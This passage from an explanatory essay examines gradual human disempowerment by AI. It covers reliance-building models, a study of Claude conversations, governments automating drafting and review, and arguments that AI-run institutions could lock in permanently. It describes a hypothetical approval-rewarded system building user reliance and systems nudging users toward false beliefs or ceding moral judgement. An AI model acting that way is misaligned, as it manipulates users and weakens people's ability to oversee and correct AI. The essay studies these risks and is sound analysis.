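where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). With η at 2% and δ at 0.5%, someone who began by ignoring a navigation app would end up obeying it on 80% of trips.

A system rewarded for approval may have an incentive to build reliance, because in the model people who already rely on it rate its answers more highly. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units at once and raises it by at most 0.01 units in each later round, and approval in each round counts 5% less than in the round before. The first such message would regain about 0.097 units in a 15-round conversation, which is too little to make it worthwhile, but about 0.102 units in a 16-round conversation, which is enough.

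A safety check on individual messages can therefore miss the problem, because every message may be harmless while reliance keeps growing. A firm cap on influence would limit the loss, and resetting the relationship often enough would remove the incentive, but neither would undo what people had already done on the system's advice. Users also still remember past conversations after the system's memory is wiped, and Oberman notes that influence can stay high after a reset if the user is trusting.

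The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out a driver who hears the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also covers only one person and one adviser. Oberman acknowledges that a cap on a whole society's reliance might not hold, because the people who enforce it would be users too.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might lead users to false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or have them act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users who submitted feedback rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm above average. In Oberman's example, building reliance lowers approval at first. If users immediately like some of the messages that build it, even keeping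 conversations very short would not remove the incentive to build reliance.

The share of worrying conversations in that feedback also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in the kind of user who submits feedback. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what people did afterwards.

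### A government that automates one step at a time

Governments already use AI for parts of their work. American congressional staff draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, though *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers in Congress, correcting these drafts takes longer than writing the bills from scratch. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that federal agencies' decisions could become harder to explain and defend. In October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of an application that drafts answers to parliamentary questions. Officials still finalise every answer, and the agency insists that it will not delegate judgement to AI (News On Japan, *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*).

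None of this is close to a loss of control. The American lawyers can still recognise a bad draft, which is the ability that matters most here.

Suppose that over several decades a government buys AI systems from different companies, and each system can only produce text for officials to read.

| Change | Why people can reverse it at first | What could prevent this later |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the rules | The officials who review drafts could write them | Those officials have retired |
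| AI reviews decisions for mistakes | The officials who write drafts could check them | Those officials have retired too |
| AI ranks proposals for ministers | Ministers could read all the proposals | Cheap drafting has produced a hundred times as many |
| AI assesses whether to keep using AI | Independent experts could give a second opinion | The experts rely on the same systems |

The first two rows show how steps that are each reversible can together cause an irreversible loss. If the government automates only drafting or only reviewing, the staff who still do the other job can train replacements. If it automates both and a generation passes, nobody is left to train either drafters or reviewers. Similarly, the town could recover from losing the land register or its backup, but not both.

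However, lost skills are a weaker barrier than they seem. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, warns that people may gradually lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making. But Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. A sailor with satellite navigation, for example, has lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The skills that matter are the ones people need to judge what a system is doing and to manage without it.

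Even those skills can come back. Suppose 10,000 officials can do the government's work unaided, 8% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. After 50 years, about 155 remain. If everyone who has the skill can train one newcomer a year, the number doubles annually and is back near 10,000 in just over six years. Retired officials, old manuals and other countries' civil servants could also help.

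Somebody still has to order and pay for those six years. A minister who proposed this would be asked how many pensions would arrive late, and would have to get the estimate from the system. Members of parliament would use the same systems to draft the repeal and judge its effects, and their voters would suffer the delays. The proposal could fail even if the systems never resisted or lied. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise or social standing to contest the decisions.

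That outcome is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, institutions that can revise the arrangement, and replacements for the system. The government in the example could run each department without AI for one week a year. This would cause some delays, but the government would find out what it could no longer do while it still had people who could teach those skills.

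### Why wouldn't people stop?

A person can give up a navigation app and lose very little, but a company that insists on human approval of every decision may lose its customers to a company that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face the same pressure from their rivals. This problem is serious but familiar. Factory owners once had a similar reason to employ children, until laws that also bound their competitors made it possible to stop. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get around it.

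Competition between AI companies lets a government drop a supplier that raises its prices or gives bad advice. But switching to another AI system brings the government no closer to managing without AI. The systems may also share the same faults, in which case many could fail together without coordinating, as in the correlated cases Carlsmith describes.

Another reply is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Threatened people organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke an upheaval large enough to redirect its development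 before it arrives.

This is a good objection to any story in which society slides into disempowerment without a struggle. It's a weaker objection to the conclusion that people end up disempowered, since the textile workers fought and lost. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that people could still lose control permanently. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers, so resistance is likely to work best before AI systems can replace the workers.

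Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. These differences may be a better protection than protest. If one large country keeps its human institutions working, others can learn from it, unless it has become too weak to resist pressure from its neighbours.

Societies have absorbed every earlier technology, from the loom to the computer. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have stayed at around 60% of American national income for more than a century, despite enormous changes in work. They think AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. If AI systems can also decide that, there may be no remaining tasks for people to move to. The argument is sound if AI becomes better and cheaper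 at nearly everything, but on the freelance projects described earlier, the best agent matched a professional less than half the time.

### From hard to reverse to permanent

"Permanent" is a much stronger claim than "hard to reverse". Jedlička's examples of lock-in, the process by which a choice becomes difficult to undo, include the width of railway tracks. Yet the United States once had more than twenty incompatible widths and replaced them with a single standard after the Civil War. The change was expensive and required a major upheaval.

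Suppose people have a 1% chance each year of regaining control. The chance that they are still without it is then 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. For disempowerment to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of ending it would have to be below about one in 1.4 million, which is far lower than any human government's yearly chance of losing power has been.

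Karnofsky's wider argument about this century relies partly on lock-in, which he named as one of its weak points in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. The researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote one, arguing that advanced AI would make it technically possible to keep an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

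Human institutions change because leaders die, their successors want something else, later generations reinterpret the founding documents, and rebels or foreign powers overthrow the government. An institution run by AI systems could remove most of these causes. It could store an exact statement of its goals, compare each system's behaviour with that of a stored original, and replace any system that had drifted. If it also controlled all the weapons, nobody could overthrow it.

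Storing the statement is much easier than applying it to situations the institution's founders never imagined. Suppose any copy of a letter has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and the institution keeps eleven copies and restores them annually by majority vote. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing the letter in a given year is about one in 2.3 billion. Voting among copies of the AI, however, would not correct a flaw they all shared.

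Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is about what would be possible, and it fits a deliberate dictatorship better than a gradual drift. Their institution requires AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to build, and someone able to choose that goal. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody is in charge, so there may be no single goal to preserve.

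But people could remain powerless even without such stability. The companies and systems that ran the world, and their goals, might change every decade without people regaining control. Whether people regained it would depend on whether they still had something to bargain with, such as land, weapons, necessary skills or a law that the systems obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.
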